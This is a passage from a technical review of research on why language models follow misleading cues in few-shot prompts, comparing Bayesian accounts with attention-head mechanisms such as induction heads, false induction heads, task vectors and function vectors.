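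The formula fits the wrong few-shot cue less well. A wrong label on a question the model can answer is evidence that the labels are unreliable, which gives the model no reason to repeat it. The formula can explain why models do repeat it only if they have a strong prior for another rule, such as "a document gives the same question the same answer each time". Such a prior is plausible for ordinary text, but it makes the other demonstrations almost irrelevant.

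### Which rule does a model prefer when two fit?

The prior odds matter most when the demonstrations fit both rules equally well. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) created this situation in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Each prompt had 16 texts labelled 0 or 1, and either of two features predicted every label. For example, the texts labelled 1 might all be positive film reviews, and those labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews. The researchers then tested the model on texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

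Two versions of GPT-3, a base model and one tuned to follow instructions, relied on sentiment much more than on features such as the length of the review, its final punctuation mark or the presence of the word "food". Sentiment may be easier for a language model to use, even though a feature like an exclamation mark is simpler to describe. A bet's result resembles sentiment because a win is good news, which might make the result rule easier for a model to pick up, though no experiment has tested this.

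When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the base model often relied on superficial features, while the tuned model usually made the intended judgement. The table shows how often each version followed the superficial feature. The last two columns show attempts to make the tuned model follow it, either by replacing half of the demonstrations with examples that only that feature could explain or by naming the feature in an instruction.

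| Competing feature | Base | Tuned | Tuned, eight such examples | Tuned, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% | 66.0% | 70.7% |
| Government text or telephone call | 89.1% | 39.5% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% | 40.1% | 34.1% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% | 35.4% | 63.4% |
| Shared words | 69.5% | 39.2% | 51.9% | 35.4% |

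The formula does not easily explain the row for negation. Eight counterexamples barely changed the tuned model's answers, although a single one shifted the odds by a factor of 99 in the worked example. Naming the feature in an instruction raised the share from 34.7% to 63.4%, so the model was able to use it. A Bayesian learner would ignore eight examples that support the negation rule only if it had an extreme prior against the rule or very little trust in the labels.

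A simpler explanation for length and shared words is that the tuned model may have been unable to judge these features well, since neither the examples nor the instruction made it follow them reliably. If so, it couldn't have applied the right rule even if it had inferred it.

Counterexamples helped GPT-3.5 much more in Chua and colleagues' bets, where mixed demonstrations cut its error rate from 48% to 13%. Expected value was probably a more natural rule for a question about good decisions than negation for a question about what follows from a sentence.

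### More demonstrations don't always strengthen a shortcut

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested a cue more like the squares. They added a meaningless word or sentence, such as "This is a shortcut.", to the demonstrations with one particular label. They then added the same text to test examples with a different label and measured how far accuracy fell.

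With four demonstrations and no trigger, OPT-13B, the largest model tested, classified 96% of one set of film reviews correctly. Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points with a trigger word and by 34 with a trigger sentence. Triggers in the demonstrations alone had little effect, so the drop came mainly from the trigger appearing in both the demonstrations and the test example.

Larger models generally lost more accuracy. One exception was on product reviews, where the trigger sentence lowered OPT-13B's accuracy by 35 points and OPT-2.7B's by 59. According to the formula, a larger model's better knowledge should protect it, but a larger model may also be better at detecting the trigger. The smallest GPT-2 lost almost no accuracy to a trigger word on film reviews because its accuracy was already close to chance.

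Two of their results contradict the formula more directly. Using eight demonstrations instead of two generally reduced the damage, although for OPT-13B the damage peaked at four demonstrations. In prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in one did more harm than a trigger in four. If each triggered demonstration adds evidence for the shortcut, four should have a stronger effect than one.

Extra demonstrations may also have made the sentiment task clearer, which could explain the first result. The second result is harder to explain this way, because the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. But all of these models are now old and weak, so the results may not hold for current ones.

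Earlier studies disagreed about how much labels matter. As Si and colleagues summarise them, Min and colleagues (2022) found that models can largely ignore whether the labels in demonstrations match the inputs. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found that models can learn from reversed labels, but that the ability to override the labels' usual meaning emerges as models get larger.

Xie and colleagues' theory is compatible with the first finding, because the questions also help the model identify the task. The second finding suggests that a model must be large enough to learn from the labels before a pattern in them can mislead it. This may partly explain why accuracy on the bets first fell with size and recovered only in the largest models.

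### Do models update their beliefs like a Bayesian?

The most precise support for the formula comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations of an unusual personality, such as a psychopath's, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. They fitted the logarithm of the odds with

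$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $b$ represents the prior, $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ how quickly additional demonstrations lose value. A further term described *steering*, in which the experimenter adds a vector to the model's internal activity, and which they interpret as a change in the prior. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

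The exponent matters for cues because the worked example counts each demonstration fully. If evidence grew with the square root of $N$ instead, ten demonstrations would count as about three, and the odds of 8.4 to 1 would shrink to about 2 to 1. The same curve may not describe spurious cues, because Bigelow and colleagues' demonstrations clearly contradicted the model's usual behaviour, while demonstrations with a spurious cue fit that behaviour and the shortcut equally well.

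Models have departed from Bayesian inference in other tests. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for the *martingale property*. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's predictions should not change, on average, after adding data sampled from those predictions. Falck and colleagues found that the models violated this property in their experiments and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That rules out exact Bayesian inference, but a model could fail this test and still give more weight to rules that fit the demonstrations better.

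Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their beliefs as evidence accumulated, for example while identifying invented proteins from experimental results. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule, while modern reasoning models could calculate the correct probabilities. This makes it unlikely that a model answering with a single letter applies Bayes' rule exactly, although stated beliefs may differ from the implicit ones that determine an answer.

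The order of the demonstrations can matter too. In the Inverse Scaling Prize's Repetitive Algebra task, the first nine solved equations have the answer 39, the tenth has the answer 35, and the correct answer to the final question is 39. McKenzie and colleagues found that larger models in several families tended to copy the most recent answer, 35.

The rule "repeat the previous answer" had worked in eight of the nine places where it could be tested, so a Bayesian who was bad at arithmetic might use it, even though both the arithmetic and the most common answer point to 39. But this Bayesian account is so flexible that researchers can use it to explain almost any answer afterwards, unless they specify the candidate rules and their priors in advance.

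The account is similarly flexible in explaining why GPT-3.5 rarely followed demonstrations whose correct option is always (A), unlike those with squares. Both patterns predict every label. A lower prior for "always choose A" could explain the difference, but nobody has measured that prior independently.

### Making a model more confident does not reliably protect it

If models follow cues because they are unsure of their own answers, they should do so less often when they are more confident. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues measured confidence before adding a cue, as the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the next best option.

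Low confidence predicted flips with an average AUROC of 0.69. This means that if we pick one flipped and one resisted question at random, there is on average a 69% chance that the model was less confident on the flipped one. Guessing would give 50% and perfect prediction 100%, so confidence predicts flips only moderately well.

The researchers then tried to change confidence directly. They computed a direction from the average difference between the model's activations on questions it answered with high and low confidence. A question's position along this direction barely predicted flips, with an average AUROC of 0.53. Confidence itself predicted them better.

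Next they added multiples of the direction to the residual stream at the position where the answer begins. In 13 settings across four model families, this changed confidence while accuracy without a cue stayed at 85% or more. Higher confidence came with fewer cued answers in 7 settings and with more in 6. At one layer of the tuned Gemma-2-9B, confidence changed by up to 0.41, while the share of cued answers changed by at most 0.03.

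There were exceptions, such as one layer of the base Gemma-2-9B, where raising confidence from 0.21 to 0.33 reduced the share of cued answers from 70% to 55%. But it is unclear whether confidence caused such effects. Gupta and colleagues tested control directions in four of the 13 settings, and in three of these, a control changed cue-following at least as much per unit change in confidence as the confidence direction did.

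This suggests that low confidence and cue-following share a cause, such as the difficulty of the question, and that confidence itself has little effect. That weakens the simple explanation that models follow the cue because they are unsure of the answer, but it weakens the Bayesian account of few-shot cues less. In the worked example, the model favours the result rule because it is uncertain about the *demonstrations*. Making it certain about the final bet alone would lower the probability of the cued answer only from 91% to 88%, because the model would still favour the wrong rule.

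The steering result is a bigger problem for the account's explanation of suggested answers, where no demonstrations have taught the model a rule. A user's opinion should carry less weight when the model is confident in its own answer. But steering may change how confident the output looks without changing how much evidence the model has for its answer. If so, the steering result doesn't test the account.

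These experiments also provide little evidence about the hindsight cue. The study's main tests use four kinds of cue, of which only the wrong few-shot cue involves demonstrations and none involves bets.

### The formula does not identify a mechanism

Even a perfect fit to a model's answers would not show which parts of the network compute the prior, compare the rules or combine them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) lists what stronger evidence would require: the model should act like a Bayesian, represent the relevant beliefs internally, use those beliefs to choose, and turn them into a choice in the way the theory prescribes.

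In one test, Gemma-2-9B recommended flights after seeing which ones a user preferred. Without special training, it performed near chance, and the prior, the update and the posterior could not be recovered from its activations. After training on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, it agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and all three quantities could be recovered from its middle layers. Changing the encoded beliefs also changed its recommendations to some extent, but no single layer or token position accounted for the effect.

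The untrained model couldn't do the flight task, so its failure doesn't show that models lack such beliefs when they follow a cue. For squares, wrong labels and bets, nobody has shown that a model represents competing rules and their probabilities. Attention heads that copy a label from a similar earlier question could produce some of the same answers without representing rules or probabilities.

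## How do attention heads copy wrong labels from the examples?

An attention head can repeat a wrong label just by finding an example that resembles the question and copying the label after it. Researchers understand this process best when the earlier text exactly matches the current text.

### Copying after an exact match

Consider the tokens "blue key red door blue". A language model will tend to continue with "key", because "key" followed "blue" the first time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain this behaviour with two attention heads in different layers:

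1. An early head attends from each token to the one before it and records that token in the residual stream. The position of "key" now holds the information "preceded by blue", and the position of "door" holds "preceded by red".
2. A later head, the *induction head*, acts at the final "blue". It gives most of its weight to the position marked "preceded by blue", which is the position of "key".
3. The induction head copies "key" from there to the current position, which makes "key" more likely as the next token.

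The later head depends on the earlier one's output, so a model with a single layer can't form the pair. The heads complete any repeated sequence in the same way, even one made of random tokens, without having stored the fact that "key" goes with "blue". Researchers usually identify induction heads by testing them on random repeated sequences.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short phase early in training, just when models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They proposed that similar heads also match text that is alike but not identical, and that this looser matching accounts for most in-context learning. They supported this by removing heads in small models, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

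### Copying the label of a similar example

Suppose the demonstrations label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", and the prompt ends with a new complaint. No sentence occurs twice, so models can't copy the label from an identical example, but they still answer "bar". In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters do this.

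An attention head uses a *key* and a *value* from each earlier position. The key determines how much weight the position receives, and the value is what the head copies. Gao and Gao found that at the label token after each demonstration, the value is the label itself and the key is the class of the sentence before it, here complaint or compliment. About twenty heads in the middle layers carry the class from the sentence to its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with these keys and copy the labels whose keys match.

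Researchers tested this by moving keys and values between pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Swapping the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt reverses the answer, and in Qwen3-4B the values at the label tokens in the upper layers accounted for 86% of that effect. Changing one demonstration from a compliment to a complaint while keeping its label also shifts the answer, but here the keys accounted for about four fifths of the effect and the values of the most selective heads for almost none. Replacing the demonstration with another sentence of the same class made hardly any difference.

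This lookup works the same way whether or not a label is correct. If the demonstrations call complaints "good", the same heads will copy "good". This copying competes with the influence of the word's meaning, and the balance between the two changes with model size. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3 base models demonstrations with swapped labels, such as "food" for sentences about animals. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, favored neither the label the demonstrations called for nor the one that fitted the meaning. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the odds were almost 3 to 1 in favor of the demonstrations' label.

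Other heads regulate the copying. Some detect whether any label has occurred twice and, if so, help switch on the lookup. Without a repeated label, the copying heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. About two dozen other heads suppress the most recent label. When Gao and Gao removed these heads in Qwen3-4B, the average preference for the right label nearly tripled, but the model became biased towards whichever label came last.

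### Correct answers lost in late layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had already looked for heads that copy false labels. They tested eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and three instruction-tuned models, on fourteen text classification datasets. They used two versions of each prompt, one with correct labels and one that gave every class the label of a different class, so that all sports might be labelled "animal" and all animals "vegetable".

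With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower under the false labels. When half of the labels were correct, the gap was 12 points. On datasets with more than two labels, the model increasingly output the wrong label assigned to that class in the demonstrations.

To see where the answer went wrong, Halawi and colleagues used a method known as the *logit lens*. It takes the calculation that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token and applies it to the residual stream after an earlier layer $\ell$:

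$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at the last position, LayerNorm rescales it, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the scores. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples had correct or false labels. In GPT-J, accuracy under the two conditions diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It then kept rising with correct labels and fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this decline *overthinking*, because on all but one dataset, GPT-J answered the falsely labelled prompts better when they stopped it after layer 16 than when they ran the whole model. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern on all fourteen datasets when they stopped it after layer 19.

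They then removed parts of the late layers in three models. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a *feed-forward* part, which processes every position separately and so can't copy a label from a demonstration.

| Model | Correct labels | False labels | False labels, no late heads | False labels, no late feed-forward parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
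| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, the late heads clearly cause much of the harm from wrong labels. They cause less of it in GPT2-XL and none in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three. Even in GPT-J, a gap of about 17 points remains after removing every late head, so part of the harm must arise earlier or in some other way.

The early correct answers also depend on the labels already having a meaning. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one set of film reviews, stopping early did no better than chance under false demonstrations. This makes sense, because the model could learn what "A" stood for only from the demonstrations. In a multiple-choice question, the listed options give each letter a meaning, but Halawi and colleagues did not test such questions.

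### Five false induction heads

Halawi and colleagues define a *false induction head* by three properties. It attends to the labels of earlier demonstrations, it prefers labels that follow inputs of the same class as the question, and it raises the probability of the false labels it attends to. They measured the first two with a single score. If $a_i$ is the head's attention from the question to the label of demonstration $i$, and $L$ is the number of different labels, the score is

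$$\sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i.$$

Suppose there are three labels and the question is "beet". A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of earlier vegetables and 0.2 on all other labels, an average of 0.1 for each of the other two classes, scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the three classes scores zero.

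The researchers calculated the scores on a toy task with plants, sports and animals, then zeroed the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of its total. Across the fourteen real datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average and lowered accuracy under correct labels by only 1.3 points. They chose the heads using only the toy task, so the same heads must copy labels in quite different tasks.

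The results behind this average varied widely by task, though. Removing the five chosen heads closed 55% of the gap on a set of film reviews, but only 6% on a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Removing five random heads closed 23% on that second task. When half of the labels were correct, removing the chosen heads closed an average of 15% of the gap.

The third property held as well. On the toy task, the five heads together raised the false label's score far more than the correct one's, while random sets of five heads raised neither label's score more than the other's. But more than half of the average gap remained after the five heads were removed. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the parts responsible, or that zeroing a head's output disturbs the model in other ways.

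### Are induction heads responsible for few-shot learning?

If false labels and correct labels reach the answer through the same heads, removing those heads should also reduce the benefit of good demonstrations. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested this in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by how well the heads matched repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with average values. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers.

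In one task, models saw ten demonstrations and had to recognise letter sequences that repeat, such as "X H X H". Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Intact | Without top 1% | Without top 3% | Without 3% random heads | Top 3% with matching blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% | 61.2% |

For the last column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked each one from attending to tokens that had followed text similar to the current text. This hurt performance about as much as removing the heads did in Llama, and more than removing them did in InternLM2, so the matching itself seems to be what matters.

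The heads also helped when the question didn't exactly match any of the examples. In another task, pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) had one label, pairs such as "couch soldier" had another, and the question used new pairs. Removing the top 3% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy with five demonstrations from 83% to 52%. On ordinary language tasks, removing these heads usually hurt performance more than removing random heads, but the size of the effect varied a good deal.

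Yin and Steinhardt (2025) challenged this conclusion a year later in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output carries a compact description of the task, in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind hardly overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing induction heads may therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

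To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

They attribute the disagreement with earlier work to this overlap, to the small models used in some studies, and above all to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads for that measure in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three more models, although those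 whose developers had added layers during training, or reused the same layers several times, relied more on induction heads.

Crosbie and Shutova did not separate the two kinds of head, so some of the effect they found may come from heads that are both. But that overlap doesn't easily explain why blocking only the matching did so much damage. The tasks may explain more of the difference. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answers were labels that already appeared in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt drew many of their tasks from a collection that includes antonyms and translations, where the answer usually isn't in any demonstration to be copied.

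A standard induction test can also pick out the wrong heads, because a head that is good at repeating random tokens doesn't necessarily copy the label of a similar sentence. When Gao and Gao removed the sixteen heads that scored highest on such a test in Llama-3.2-3B, the model's preference for the right label *rose* by about one nat, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. In that model, these heads had been hindering the label lookup. Halawi and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring heads on labelled examples.

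Removing too few heads can also mislead, by understating the effect of copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that five induction heads, identified by their behaviour, accounted for only 61% of one model's ability to copy from earlier text. The rest came from other heads that each contributed almost nothing alone. Gao and Gao found label copying just as spread out. Removing any one copying head barely changed the answer, but removing twenty together had a clear effect. So even if removing five heads closes only 39% of a gap, copying could still cause much more of it. This objection is weaker against Yin and Steinhardt, who removed up to 20% of all heads.

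The evidence suggests that some attention heads copy wrong labels by finding examples of the same class as the input and repeating their labels, but it does not support the broader claim that the heads that repeat random sequences drive all few-shot learning.

### The wrong few-shot cue is the closest fit

In the wrong few-shot cue, the final question already appears among the examples with a wrong label, so the most similar example supplies the cued answer. Because the lookup has no step that checks the label, copying also explains why a model would follow a label that contradicts what it learned in training. The Bayesian formula could not easily explain this. An instruction to ignore incorrect labels could still weaken the copying, but these studies did not test one.

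However, the head must pick the right demonstration. Every demonstration has "Answer: (" before its letter, so a head that matches only the last few tokens would match them all equally well. The match has to extend back to the question. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows an induction head to match several recent tokens. Gao and Gao showed that a label token can store the class of the sentence before it, but they did not test whether it can store which of several questions came before.

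Another difference is that most of Halawi and colleagues' results come from dozens of demonstrations with consistently false labels, whereas this cue has one false label among one to five correct ones. Gupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they patched heads on the cue itself. They describe the heads they found as related to the false induction heads.

If this cue works through the lookup that Gao and Gao traced, it should be weaker in short prompts where no answer letter occurs twice. How much weaker should depend on the model, since in prompts without a repeated label, Qwen3-4B gave one of the labels only 10% of the time, but Llama-3.2-3B did so 67% of the time. If the question itself is repeated exactly, the cue might also work without a repeated letter, because ordinary induction heads could find the earlier copy. Chua and colleagues' prompts vary the number of demonstrations,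 so the prediction would be easy to check with them.

### The squares cue needs more than a copied label

To follow the square reliably, the model has to find the marked option in the final question and copy its letter. Copying a label from the demonstrations does not produce the squares effect. In the planets example, the first two answers are (B) and (A), and the square in the last question is beside (B), so copying a label would give the cued answer only if the model happened to copy the first one.

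An attention head could do that last step, but something must first direct it to the square. The square stood beside a different letter in each demonstration. The demonstrations share a relation between the square and the answer, which no single label expresses.

Unlike the squares, each of Tang and colleagues' trigger sentences always accompanied the same label. A model could find demonstrations with the trigger and copy their label, so larger models' sensitivity to such triggers isn't evidence of how they follow squares.

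Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used a test that distinguishes copying an example from combining its parts. Their prompts define endings for made-up words. For instance, "-or" might mean "big", "-um" might mean "one" and "-nak" might mean "many". The model sees a word for one big thing, ending in "-or-um", and must produce the form for many big things. The correct ending is "-or-nak", but copying the closest example gives "-or-um".

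Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied form and eight the correct one, with three in between. Size didn't determine which form a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings. Disabling the heads that favoured copying made the copied form less likely in several models but didn't change the overall preference. Yang and colleagues trained ten such heads in a small model to ignore the misleading ending almost completely, but the model still never produced the correct form.

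Removing copying heads can restore an answer the model is able to find, as with the false labels, but it can't give the model an ability it lacks. The experiment shows that some models combine information from several places in a prompt, which following the squares also requires, but it doesn't show that they use the same process for the squares.

### The hindsight cue first needs a class

The bets are closer to label copying than the squares are, because Y always goes with a win and N with a loss. A model could recognise that the last player won, find earlier players who won, and copy their Y. To do this, it must first turn descriptions such as "ends up earning" into something like the class "won", both in the demonstrations and in the final bet.

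Gao and Gao's lookup could in principle match a new bet to earlier bets with the same result and copy their labels. It worked for sentences that only imply good or bad sentiment, as the result of a bet does. Their results also suggest why a weak model might match bets by result rather than by expected value. The lookup never learned to use features that the model did not represent clearly, such as whether a word has an even number of letters. When the researchers wrote the missing class into the label tokens by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. A model that doesn't work out whether a bet has good expected value can't use that to find similar earlier bets, but it can still match bets by whether they won.

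That is a hypothesis, because none of these studies examined attention heads on the bets. The model may answer Y without copying it, since "yes" is a natural answer to whether a winner decided well. Gao and Gao found that the influence of a label's ordinary meaning operates largely outside the copying heads. Replacing Y and N with "foo" and "bar" would remove that influence. If a model still gave the winners' label, it must have learned the label from the demonstrations, and patching could then test whether copying heads were responsible.

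## Do the examples become a stored rule inside the model?

A language model can condense a set of demonstrations into a single vector. When researchers insert this vector into a prompt without demonstrations, the model often still performs the task. A model that follows a cue may therefore have worked out a rule, such as "choose the marked option", and applied it to the final question, rather than copying a label from one example. Experiments support this idea for simple tasks such as translating a word, but no published study seems to have tested it on the squares or the bets.

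### Task vectors and function vectors

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model continues with "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether models store the rule separately from the question:

1. They ended the demonstrations with an unrelated word, as in "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer. This is the *task vector*.
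2. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the residual stream at the arrow, after the same layer, with the saved vector.
3. They let the remaining layers produce an answer.

The model's input did not include "Corn" when it formed the vector, so the vector could not already contain "Yellow". Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, the figure was 10 to 20%.

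In another test, the demonstrations showed how to pick the last item of a list, and the model did so 95% of the time. When Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for picking the *first* item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time, even though the demonstrations still showed how to pick the last. A vector can therefore encode a rule for selecting something from the current question, as a rule about squares would have to do.

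In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built a similar vector from the outputs of attention heads. They shuffled the labels in the demonstrations so the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on prompts with unshuffled labels, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They summed the average outputs of the heads that raised it most (ten heads for GPT-J) to get the *function vector*, which they added to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers.

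| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks and include only questions that the model answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores, not the model's overall accuracy.

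### What a single vector cannot do

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the original ones. In a simplified transformer, one demonstration supports only a *rank-one* map, $W = uv^\top$, whose outputs are all multiples of the vector $u$. Such a map can't swap two different vectors $x$ and $y$ unless $y = -x$. If $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, both vectors are multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice to $x$ gives back $x$, so $c^2 = 1$, and $y$ must be $x$ or $-x$.

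Llama-7B showed the predicted weakness. Its task vectors worked for converting lowercase letters to uppercase (91%) and uppercase to lowercase (99%). When the task was to switch each letter to the opposite case, accuracy was 100% with demonstrations but 55% with the vector, because the model found the right letter but not reliably the right case.

The results also depend on which token positions are used, and how many. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only when taken from certain colon tokens, and that they failed to make Gemma 3 models perform the task without demonstrations. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), replacing the activity at one position never transferred the task, even though a classifier could identify the task from the activity there every time. Replacing it at several positions,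 about 30% of the way through the layers, transferred the task in 96% of cases.

According to that paper, the earlier methods succeeded because averaging over many prompts captures information that each prompt spreads over several positions. This explanation fits Todd and colleagues' method but not that of Hendel and colleagues, who took each vector from a single prompt. Differences in tasks and prompt formats may explain the rest of the disagreement.

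Other researchers have replaced the fixed vector with more flexible alternatives. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) describes several, including one that trains a small language model to generate a new vector for each input.

### Learning that 3 + 3 = 7

Most of these tasks have one step. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies a two-step task called off-by-one addition. The examples "1+1=3, 2+2=5" are followed by 3+3, and the answer that fits them is 7. All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned this to some extent and improved with more examples. In this test, that answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

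To find the heads responsible in Gemma-2-9B, Ye and colleagues used *path patching*. They ran the model on ordinary sums and on off-by-one sums, then put one head's output from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run. Unlike in plain activation patching, they let the change reach only one chosen destination, such as the final scores or a particular later head. If the model's preference moved from 7 back towards 6, the head was sending part of the "+1" along that path. Working backwards from the answer, they found three groups of heads:

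| Group | Number and layers | Where the heads attend | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8, layers 29 to 38 | From an example's answer to the equals sign before it | Record how the answer differs from the expected sum |
| Function-induction heads | 6, layers 25 to 39 | From the last equals sign to the examples' answers | Bring "+1" to the new sum |
| Consolidation heads | 4, last two layers | To the current token and the first token of the prompt | Combine the competing signals |

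At the equals sign in "1+1=3", the model predicts 2. The next token is 3, and previous-token heads record the mismatch at that token. At the end of the prompt, function-induction heads collect the recorded differences and add one to the sum that earlier layers computed. They resemble ordinary induction heads, except that they retrieve a change to apply instead of a token to repeat.

With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function-induction heads with the outputs those heads produce during ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed little.

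The "+1" was spread across several heads. One raised the score of the next number, another raised the scores of all larger digits, and others lowered the scores of the original number or the one below it. The researchers added the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that only repeated numbers ("2=2, 3="), and the combined effect favoured 4.

The account is incomplete because the identified heads reproduced only 78% of the difference between ordinary and off-by-one addition. The role of the consolidation heads is also unclear, since their combined effect worked against adding the extra 1. Gemma did better when the right answer had appeared among the examples, so ordinary copying probably helps in those cases.

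The same heads also affect the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues shifted every label by one letter, so that (A) became (B), and the model learned to shift its own answers. On questions about government and politics, removing the six heads reduced the share of shifted answers to 12%, and removing all nine reduced it to almost zero.

### False demonstrations as a second step

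Ye and colleagues use this result to reinterpret the false labels that Halawi and colleagues studied. They write both tasks as

$$z = f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ is the familiar task and $f$ a change that the examples impose on its result. In off-by-one addition, $g$ adds and $f$ adds one more. With false labels, $g$ might recognise a news story as business and $f$ replace "business" with "science". On this view, the correct answers in the early layers are the output of $g$, and the late layers apply $f$.

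They also warn against trying to make models more truthful by removing the heads that apply $f$, because the same heads help with legitimate tasks such as simple ciphers.

However, this form of the theory doesn't fit the squares demonstrations. Every label in them is correct, so there is no mismatch to record, and the only $f$ they support is one that leaves the answer unchanged. No fixed $f$ could turn the right letter into the marked one either, because the pairing can vary between final questions. The right answer might be (C) with the mark beside (B) in one question, and (A) with the mark beside (D) in the next.

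In the wrong few-shot cue, only one demonstration contains a mismatch, and the others support leaving the answer unchanged. A simpler explanation for this cue's effect is that the model copies the label of the repeated question.

### Squares: a rule, then a search

A different two-step process would explain the squares. The demonstrations could set up the rule "choose the marked option", and other heads could then find the mark in the final question and fetch the letter beside it. This is a hypothesis, but Hendel and colleagues' list tasks show that demonstrations can produce a rule for selecting an item, and another study traced how a model carries out such a selection.

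*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-70B finds, for example, the fruit in a list. In some attention heads, the question "is this a fruit?" is encoded in the *query*, the vector that a head compares with the keys of earlier positions. When the researchers moved this query into a prompt asking for a vehicle, the heads attended to the fruit in the new list, and the model chose the fruit 86% of the time. Removing 79 such heads, under 2% of the total, cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%.

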